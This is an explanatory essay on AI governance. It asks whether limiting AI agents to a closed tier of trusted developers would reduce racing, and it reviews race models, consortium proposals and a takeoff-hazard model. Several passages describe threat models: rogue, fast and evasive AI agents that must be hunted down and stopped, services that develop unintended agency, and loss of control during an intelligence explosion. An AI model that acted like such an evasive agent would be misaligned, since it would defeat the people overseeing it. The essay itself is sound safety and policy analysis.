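# Would limiting AI agents to a closed tier of trusted developers reduce racing and allow caution?

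## What is a closed tier of AI developers, and why might it be safer?

A closed tier is a proposed arrangement in which only a few trusted parties, called members, may develop AI agents, and the members enforce the ban on everyone else. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. Outsiders, the parties denied AI agents, would still have AI services. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or flagging a suspicious payment, and has no continuing goals of its own.

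A closed tier is meant to ease worries about competition by removing most of the competitors. Several companies, and the governments that back them, are trying to build more capable AI, and each can fear that a faster rival will take the market or the strategic advantage. Racing means developing faster, or with fewer precautions, than one would choose if no rival could get ahead. Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, and the heads of some leading AI companies publicly called for it in 2026. It is doubtful that companies in open competition can keep promises to do this. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) objected that the voluntary safety policies of the time let a company drop its commitments once it judged a competitor reckless.

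### Services, agents and the policing problem

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops the distinction between agents and services at book length. Drexler starts from how developers actually make AI. Research consists of tasks, and AI automates them one after another, including the tasks of AI research, so AI can come to speed up its own progress without any one system rewriting itself. The result is a growing stock of services, including the service of developing new services. On this account, agents are one kind of product, and progress does not depend on them. Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly pictured advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself until it outstrips humanity.

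Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, yet each job ends when the text is translated, and nothing in the task rewards planning beyond that. Drexler thinks that many such services together could supply nearly everything people want from a general-purpose agent, so an agent with open-ended goals would add little value and a good deal of risk.

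Drexler counts some agents as services, such as a self-driving car, which perceives, plans and acts, but only within a bounded job. He also writes that no sharp line separates agents from non-agents, and that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A rule reserving agents for a few parties would therefore have to set a cutoff based on how broad a system's goals are and how closely it is supervised.

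Drexler's claim about defence matters most for a closed tier. He expects that broad AI services of superhuman quality will, or readily could, exist before agents of the same quality, so people could use the services to prepare. Competing teams of AI systems would design attacks and countermeasures in simulations that favour the attackers, and security services would deploy the best countermeasures, with ample resources, before any dangerous agent existed. Surveillance of physical activity would put an upper bound on an untrusted actor's capabilities, and defenders would keep enough force ready to stop it. A hostile agent would already be outmatched when it arrived, because superhuman skill gives dominance only to someone who alone has it. Drexler offers this as an abstract sketch, which relies on the order of arrival and the defenders' greater resources and is not based on a working system.

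Drexler leaves open how many parties should develop AI, but his report raises a problem that leads to a two-level arrangement. Unless something constrains them, comprehensive AI services could also build dangerous agents. Relying on services alone therefore requires a rule against agents, and someone to enforce it by finding hidden projects and stopping agents that are already running. If services under human direction are enough for that work, the enforcers can follow the rule like everyone else. Drexler leans toward this view, arguing that machines may have to handle fast tactical responses but people can still choose among strategies at a human pace.

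If, instead, catching a fast and evasive agent takes a system that can pursue it over many steps with little supervision, the enforcers need agents of their own. The closed tier is this group of enforcers, who are exempt from the rule they enforce. The exemption has to stay small, or the rule is meaningless. The case for a closed tier depends on whether policing agents requires agents, which is an unsettled technical question. If it does, members must also keep improving their agents to stay ahead of any that an outsider might build in secret.

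### Three published designs

The published designs closest to a closed tier of enforcers differ from it in who develops AI, who does the policing, and their predicted effect on racing.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Signatory states would prohibit anyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of training runs, would refuse runs above the cap, and export controls on specialised chips would help enforce it. Narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before because, the paper argues,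 they take supervised actions rather than autonomous ones, which is close to Drexler's distinction.

Computing power is a rough stand-in for that distinction, because a very large model might only translate while a small, efficient one might run as an agent. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms will weaken the link between computing power and capability, and they would lower the cap over time to compensate.

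The MAGIC proposal uses the term "safety tax" for the competitive disadvantage of building safer systems. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more capable and easier to sell, so unsafe systems win in a competitive market. A sole developer can accept this disadvantage without losing customers to a less cautious rival. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model of 2023, and try to build provably safe systems of equal ability. It would move on to slightly more capable systems only after succeeding; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This is the strictest pacing rule of the three designs, but also the most speculative, since the paper acknowledges that it lacks substantial evidence for safer architectures and leaves political feasibility aside.

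In that paper the signatory states do most of the enforcing. In Miotti's own version, MAGIC would develop the technology and also implement the cap, maintain an emergency system for halting AI development anywhere, and prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. He adds that the cap would free MAGIC's researchers from a dangerous race. This is very nearly a closed tier with a single member, but the proposal still distinguishes permitted from prohibited development by computing power, and MAGIC would not necessarily use agents to police anyone.

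In January 2026, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a more political design in *An international project to develop AGI*. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make routine decisions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's cap, without the project's approval. Approved developers would have to accept checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

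MacAskill argues that a monopoly, even a short one, would give the project "breathing space" to slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do much of the work of AI research and progress accelerates sharply. He thinks that being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, because far more labour will be available for safety once AI systems can do research, so a month gained then is worth more than a month gained earlier. Countries that stay outside but keep to the rules would receive a share of profits and access to some models, partly to discourage them from stealing the technology or racing to match it.

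The version of MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* on Forethought's website weighs the prospect of less racing against concentration and abuse of power and a loss of innovation. It also lists a drawback relative to a purely American project, the danger that bureaucracy would leave an international project behind its competitors. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that the intelligence explosion will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If either happens, the extra time a monopoly provides is less valuable.

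The third design, by contrast, would add a competitor and close entry to nobody. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but without the scale to compete alone. It proposes that they pool computing power, researchers and data to build their own frontier models, those at or near the most capable in the world. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

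Abecassis and colleagues see a safety benefit in their proposed partnership. It would not owe shareholders quick profits, and by offering scarce researchers a responsible employer, it might start a race to the top in which others improve their conduct to keep their staff. Yet they also want it to track or even surpass the frontier, and they urge governments to act before the opportunity passes, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Their blueprint is useful for judging a closed tier because it describes the effects of exclusion. In their account, a country without frontier models must choose between depending on foreign systems that their owners can restrict or withdraw and falling behind economically and militarily. A closed tier would impose the same choice on outsiders by law.

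### The safety case as a chain

The argument that a closed tier is safer has four steps:

1. The ban closes entry, so fewer parties compete to develop AI agents.
2. Fewer competitors race less.
3. Less racing yields time, because a developer can slow down without losing its place.
4. The time goes into alignment work, the research and testing meant to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend.

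Each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who gave each of the four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about 41 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a person can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Some benefits do not depend on this chain, or on anyone racing less. MacAskill expects a monopoly to make it easier to protect model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a system, and to ban particularly dangerous uses outright.

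Drexler gives reason to doubt that entry would stay closed. He expects the capacity for AI research to spread across many organisations and finds it hard to imagine most of it concentrated in one place. An outsider with excellent AI services, including ones that write and test AI software, would already have much of what it needs to build an agent in secret. But he allows that if progress accelerates steeply and depends on proprietary tools, the leader could get far ahead of the rest, and closing entry would then be easier.

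Another objection is that members of the closed tier would still race one another even with the ban in place. On this view, having fewer competitors would not necessarily reduce racing, because each member of a small group of strong rivals may see a better chance of winning, and a larger prize, than it would in a crowd.

Even if a closed tier reduces racing among its members, outsiders could keep them from gaining more time. A developer's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, usually measured in months, and it limits how long the developer can pause without being overtaken. Members who stop racing one another still lose their lead if outsiders keep working, whether in secret or in a country that never accepted the ban. MacAskill's organisation has considered the same pressure from outsiders in an analysis of a single Western project.

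The objection that a developer without rivals has less reason to be careful challenges the last step of the argument, that developers would use the extra time for alignment work. A monopolist could instead use it to pursue profit or power, or do little with it. MacAskill's second thoughts are also relevant here. If commercial incentives will make AI systems reliable, a monopoly would remove the incentives that come from customers being able to go elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a diverse set of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised institution, so a month of work inside the consortium might achieve less than a month outside it.

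### One member or several, companies or states

A closed tier with only one member has no racing inside it, though pressure from outsiders and the member's own motives can still push it to hurry. Several members may race each other, so they need a common limit on development speed that binds them all. But they can also check one another and try different approaches to alignment.

Some designs fall between the two. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would weaken security and control somewhat. The design depends on that coordination, but they do not explain what would hold the laboratories to a shared pace. Forethought's project could contract its work to more than one company. The project could set the pace, though the companies might still compete for the next contract. Drexler suggests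 dividing complementary capabilities among organisations so that they depend on one another. This would make racing less attractive, since a member that needs the others to finish an agent cannot win alone.

It also matters whether the members are companies or states. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries. These companies would race for revenue and investors, and a government could impose a common rule on them by law. But companies have no authority to police outsiders, especially abroad, so a tier of companies would need a state's backing to enforce its ban.

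States have that power over their own territory and can use trade controls beyond it. But no higher authority holds them to a common rule, and they compete for security as well as money. Drexler points to the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive weapons look threatening to the other because they could also be used to attack. Agents that a state holds for policing would look threatening for the same reason. MacAskill writes that if the United States pursued AGI alone, other countries might withhold chipmaking equipment, found a rival project modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, or even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He considers many of these threats unlikely at present but expects that to change if governments come to believe that AGI is close. A tier of companies from a single country could provoke the same response, because foreign governments would see it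 as backed by its home state.

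## Are developers more careful when they have fewer competitors?

Most formal work on whether fewer competitors race less starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and any of them can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. In most settings, the teams take more care when there are fewer of them. How much more depends on which teams drop out and what the others know about each other. The founders of a closed tier would have some influence over both.

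### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for everything that helps it build AI quickly apart from taking risks. Capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

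A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When e is above 0, each team has a reason to cut precautions, because it wants to win, and a reason to keep them, because a win that ends in disaster is worth nothing.

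The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters relative to recklessness. When µ is 1, a team that abandons every precaution gains an advantage equal to the difference in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When µ is 4, it gains only a quarter of the difference at that level, so recklessness seldom decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone, under three assumptions about information:

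- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This sounds odd, but the paper argues that it was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.
- **Private information.** Each team knows its own capability and nobody else's.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability.

With no information, all n teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e × s. It also slightly raises the chance of disaster if it wins, but this is a loss only in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure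 exceeds 1. A team with many competitors would rarely have won by being careful, so it has little to lose by taking more risk.

With private information, safety rises with capability, because a strong team will probably win without cutting back on safety. The safety level is s = c/(e × n − e + 1), again capped at 1. The danger comes from races in which even the winner has low capability.

### When everyone can see the gap

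The case with public information is the easiest to follow, and the closest to an industry in which companies publish test results for their models. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up in capability by a gap Δ, and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must make up the gap by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success is then at most s − Δ, so winning that way is worth at most that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e.

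In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its gap over the second team divided by enmity, capped at one. Raising safety further would tempt the runner-up to overtake and win, while lowering it would add danger without improving the leader's position. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes complete precautions.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the gap of 0.2 leads the leader to choose a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. The runner-up chooses 0.2. Both teams then score 0.5 (capability minus safety), so the leader would fall behind if it were any more careful. The runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety further, because a narrow win would be worth 0.2 to it and standing aside is also worth 0.2, half of the leader's safety level.

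The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the gaps between the top two teams that random capabilities could produce. With µ = 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. At enmity 0.5, the chance that the leader is far enough ahead to take complete precautions falls from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. The paper's formula for the chance of disaster at that enmity reduces to 1 − (2 − 0.5^n)/(n + 1), which gives 41.7 per cent for two teams and 67.2 per cent for five. The table applies the paper's formulas for all three settings to the same case.

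| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.5% | 81.8% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, but they show that the result depends strongly on enmity as well as on the number of teams. Two teams with enmity of 1 and public information face a danger of 66.7 per cent, almost exactly the figure for five teams with enmity of 0.5. In the model, then, replacing five moderately hostile developers with two very hostile ones would barely change the danger.

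All the teams would prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, calculates a team's average payoff from the average safety level. For two teams with public information, that payoff is about 0.44, compared with 0.75 if both took complete precautions. Neither team can reach the higher payoff alone, because a team that becomes more careful by itself loses the race.

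### Which competitors leave

A closed tier would probably include the strongest developers, since they are the hardest to exclude and the most useful as enforcers. With public information, only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's choice. If a ban removed the bottom three of five teams, that gap would not change, so the danger would stay at 67.2 per cent. The lower figure of 41.7 per cent applies only to two teams that happened to be the only entrants, not to the top two of a larger field.

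Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. Their model supports this most clearly for a merger of the leading teams. If the top two of five teams merged and were no more capable together than the first had been alone, their nearest rival would be the former third team. The same calculation for that wider gap gives a danger of 37.5 per cent. Four teams would remain, but the race would be safer than one between two random entrants. By this reasoning, a tier should bring the leading teams into one project, and excluding the trailing teams matters much less.

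Excluding weaker teams does help in the other two settings, because a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has to allow for any of them being close behind. But a developer that governments admitted to the tier as one of the two strongest in the world would learn something about its own capability and its rival's.

### Where extra teams do no harm

Armstrong and colleagues found one setting in which more teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams gamble, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This effect outweighs the extra competition once ability matters much more than recklessness, a ratio the model calls µ. At enmity 0.5, five teams become safer than two when µ passes about 3.8. At µ = 4, the danger is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. The benefit is small because the danger is already low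 at that point.

The paper also states that extra teams strictly increase the danger when teams have no information, but its formula gives zero danger until enmity times the number of teams (e × n) exceeds µ. At µ = 3 and enmity 0.5, as many as six teams could compete and all take complete precautions.

A single team also takes complete precautions, and this is the most important comparison for a tier with one member. In this model, the only drawback of precautions is that they make a team fall behind its rivals. A team with no rivals cannot fall behind, so it chooses complete safety, and the danger falls from 41.7 per cent to zero. Because this result follows directly from the model's assumption, it does not show that monopoly is safe. The model does not represent a sole developer that wants revenue sooner, underestimates the danger or finds safety work expensive, so it cannot be used to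 test how a monopolist would behave.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a monopolist takes risks because better technology raises its profits. The paper models two firms developing a technology, each earning more as its own version improves and less as its rival's does. Each advance at the frontier raises the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that development causes a catastrophe if none has happened yet. A monopolist stops when the proportional gain in profit from a small further advance no longer exceeds the hazard. It therefore accepts more danger when the profits from better technology are larger.

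In this model, two rivals never stop earlier than the monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers a firm's return on its own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. They also find an upper limit on how far the rivals go, and in several of their worked examples it is close to the monopolist's stopping point. In those cases, rivalry adds only a little to the danger, most of which comes from the value of the technology itself. The upper limit holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

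### Does it help to know your rival's strength?

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but the body of the paper qualifies this. Teams with no information are never more dangerous than teams with some, but public information can be safer than private information, as it is throughout the table above. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. At µ = 4, the danger is 12.0 per cent with public information and 4.7 per cent with private. A race with public information is dangerous if the runner-up is close behind the leader, while one with private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes rare much faster than a close runner-up as µ grows.

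*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes one of the model's strongest assumptions, that the team with the highest score always wins. In its version, two states compete and luck plays a part, with a parameter called decisiveness, m, setting how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the public-information equilibrium becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues found, in which the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity.

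Less decisive races are generally safer, because skipping precautions improves a developer's odds of winning by less. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes a race safer. Knowing a rival's capability can make both developers more careful if they are far apart, or less careful if they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger except when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous setting when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77 per cent of the time.

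Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed two close rivals where they stood, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model's categories, so the cases explain the mechanism better than they test it.

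Members of a closed tier would know more about each other than today's companies do, through joint enforcement and inspection. On this account, that knowledge would make them more careful if the outcome still depends heavily on chance, and less careful if they are evenly matched and a small lead almost decides the race. An intelligence explosion, when advocates of a tier most want caution, could make small leads decisive because the first team to reach it would pull away quickly.

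### Splitting resources, and the worst number of rivals

In the models so far, being careful slows a team down, but safety work does not use up a budget. In practice, it takes staff and computing power that could otherwise go into more capable systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

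They found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on reaching AGI first and a smaller share on safety, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This is good evidence for the part of the safety case's second step that matters for a tier, which is that consolidation would shift some of the same chips and researchers towards safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that more labs make each lab race harder when the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of labs.

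Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the danger. Dziuda explains the racing in larger markets in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. Because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

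The same threshold determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer in a market with few firms, because firms can invest in both speed and safety, but more dangerous in a crowded market. A small tier that attracted new investment, beyond what the old industry had, could therefore develop AGI both sooner and more safely. It would not provide the extra time that the third and fourth steps of the argument rely on.

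*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) weakens the case for a closed tier, because it finds that the race is most dangerous with two rivals and becomes safer with each one added. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is stronger in the competition for a prize, but past an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Only the loosest player affects the danger, so a stricter player would give up strength without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends on the player that most wants to win.

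A player gains more from slightly loosening its restrictions when it has fewer rivals. Against one equal rival, doing so noticeably improves its odds of winning, but against nine it hardly changes them. In Polborn's formula, this part of the incentive is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The harm a player suffers in a catastrophe barely changes with N, since it is destroyed however many others there are.

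Polborn gives an example where the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. If a small advantage strongly affects who wins, the formula gives a chance of catastrophe of 41.7 per cent with two players, 32.0 per cent with five and 21.1 per cent with ten. If it has a tenth of that influence, the figures are 6.7, 4.5 and 2.6 per cent. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is completely reckless, because no player can reduce the danger by holding back alone. The finding that the danger falls as the number of players rises also assumes that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe.

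Polborn's first figure for two players happens to match the one from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but as more players enter, danger rises in Armstrong's model and falls in Polborn's. Armstrong's teams differ in ability, so each new entrant makes a close runner-up more likely. Polborn's players all have the same ability, so a new entrant only dilutes the reward for recklessness. His later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda drops the assumption that restraint is free, and in that model more firms mean more danger.

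The later assumption is closer to how AI companies work, since testing and alignment research compete with capability research for the same chips. On balance, the models support having fewer developers, but they give much weaker support to a tier of exactly two well-matched members, because two equals have the most to gain from a small advantage. In Polborn's formula, a lone developer also has no incentive to be reckless, but this is because, as in the older model, it wins the prize however weak its technology is.

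### Counting the attempts

Another argument for having few developers would hold even if none of them raced. Each project that builds a powerful AI might fail, and if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, every additional project raises the risk. Suppose each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of failure. The chance that at least one fails is 5 per cent with one project, 9.75 per cent with two and about 40 per cent with ten.

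The race model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out, since the losing teams never build anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues add part of it in an extension where the loser's precautions also count towards overall safety, as they would if both states ran risky tests during the race. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state's precautions partly protect a rival's victory, which it values less than its own. In the setting with no information, if both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.5, each state chooses three quarters as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

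The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on the projects failing independently. Developers who train similar systems on similar data, with similar methods for making them follow instructions, are likely to make the same mistakes. If a flaw in the common method causes the whole 5 per cent risk, then either every project fails or none does, and ten projects are no more dangerous than one. Polborn's model assumes this extreme case, with one unknown threshold for everybody, so a second project at the same level adds no danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm's technology.

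The risk is probably partly shared between projects and partly independent. Suppose half of each project's risk comes from a flaw that all of them share and half from its own mistakes. Two projects then give a combined risk of about 7.4 per cent, and ten give about 25 per cent. That is five times the risk of a single project, compared with eight times if the risks were fully independent. Nobody knows the real split, and it could change. Companies that keep their methods secret might develop more varied methods and so make more independent mistakes, while a tier that shared its safety research would make its members' methods more alike.

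A tier would rarely cut the number of projects from ten to one, because the leading developers are already few. Going from three projects to two lowers the combined risk only from 14.3 to 9.75 per cent, even if every mistake is independent. That benefit would disappear if a modest loss of care raised each remaining project's risk from 5 to 7.4 per cent.

The argument also assumes that one failure cannot be contained. Drexler expects that well-prepared defenders with strong AI services could stop a single rogue agent. If he is right, additional projects would be much less dangerous and could even be useful, because another developer's competent system might help contain the one that failed. A first failure that did only limited damage would also warn everyone who shared the flaw.

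Finally, having fewer companies does not necessarily mean fewer attempts to build powerful agents. A single developer that trains ten generations of increasingly capable agents takes ten risks, and each generation may fail in ways the last did not. A closed tier reduces this danger only if its members build fewer powerful systems in total, or learn enough between systems to make each attempt safer.

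## How much time could a tier gain, and what would the time be worth?

Slowing down makes a tier safer only if its members learn something useful in the extra months. Gan quantifies this in a model of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from fully automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The figures come from one economist's working paper and most of the inputs are assumptions, so they describe a scenario rather than a forecast, but they show what must be true for a delay to be worthwhile.

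### How delay lowers the risk

Each lab in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and the same chips can do all three jobs. At full speed, a lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

Capability research speeds up during the takeoff because stronger models help with it. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The stock of chips also doubles every six months, but four times the computing power only doubles the pace of progress.

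As a result, a lab has to cut its research a great deal to gain a little time. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts T months, where 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x). At x = 50, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If the lab halves x to 25, its pace falls by only 29 per cent because of the diminishing returns. With a fixed stock of chips, the takeoff would then last about 25.5 months. But the stock keeps growing, so the lab reaches each later stage with more chips, and the takeoff lasts 22.1 months, a gain of about four months. To gain a full year, the lab must cut x to 7.7.

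The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, and it has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

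hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

When safety research runs at full speed, S grows by 0.086 a month. A year of research at that rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

Slowing down therefore lets a lab reach each capability level knowing more, but it also keeps the lab exposed for longer at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff). A cumulative hazard of H gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to about 1.39. For labs at full speed, one more month of delay removes about 0.108 through extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through extra exposure. The value of the month is about 0.083 (the figures are rounded), which would lower the chance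 of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

### What a common rule would gain

Gan compares labs that each choose their own research share with labs under a common rule that sets one share to maximise their combined payoff. Three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same three labs take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

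| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
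| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule that produces the 69 months is close to a complete halt. It cuts the research share by a factor of more than 800 but makes the takeoff less than four times as long, because the growing stock of chips keeps driving progress. Few tiers could sustain it for that long while outsiders kept working. The row with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what a tier might manage. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing its own companies while China carried on. In Gan's model, a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, a large gain that still leaves an enormous risk.

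The timing of the extra months also matters. Gan assumes that, at full speed, the second half of the climb in capability takes only the last three months but carries three quarters of the hazard. With a fixed research share, his equations put 11 of the 12 extra months in the first half, and the second half grows only from 2.9 to 3.8 months. Even under the 69-month rule, the second half lasts less than five months. Nearly all the safety in the model therefore comes from what labs learn while their systems are still comparatively weak, and Gan assumes this knowledge works equally well on the strongest systems.

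The AI Futures Project criticises fixed shares of computing power for this reason. It would prefer outside assessors to estimate the risk each company is running and the government to cap it, so that a company could move quickly at first and slow down when its systems became dangerous. In its view, time is worth more at that point, partly because the AI systems could then help with alignment and governance. To do the most good, a tier's common rule would have to be tied to risk, which is much harder to measure than a share of chips.

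A long slowdown also builds up computing power that members could return to research at any moment. The AI Futures Project warns that this could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement breaks down. Under Gan's equations, labs that followed the 69-month rule for 60 months would make about a third of the total capability gain. If they then returned to full speed, they would make the rest in under two weeks. In the model, this does little harm because the labs already have five years of safety knowledge to protect them. In reality, researchers would have studied only systems from the lower third of the capability range before the rest arrived.

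### The prize and the shared hazard

Labs in the model have two reasons to go faster than a common rule would allow. First, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a prize for commercial leadership. Second, a catastrophe caused by any one lab destroys them all, but each lab ignores the danger it creates for its rivals.

Gan expresses both as a hurdle, the amount of hazard that one more month of delay must remove for a lab to accept the delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much the lab prefers money sooner), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of that, the ignored hazard for 0.005, and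 the contest for 0.075. Under a common rule only the discounting remains, so the racing hurdle is 33 times as high as the hurdle under the rule.

The contest looks overwhelming here partly because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then worked backwards to how much a head start would have to matter. He found that a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 per cent of the time instead of a third. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

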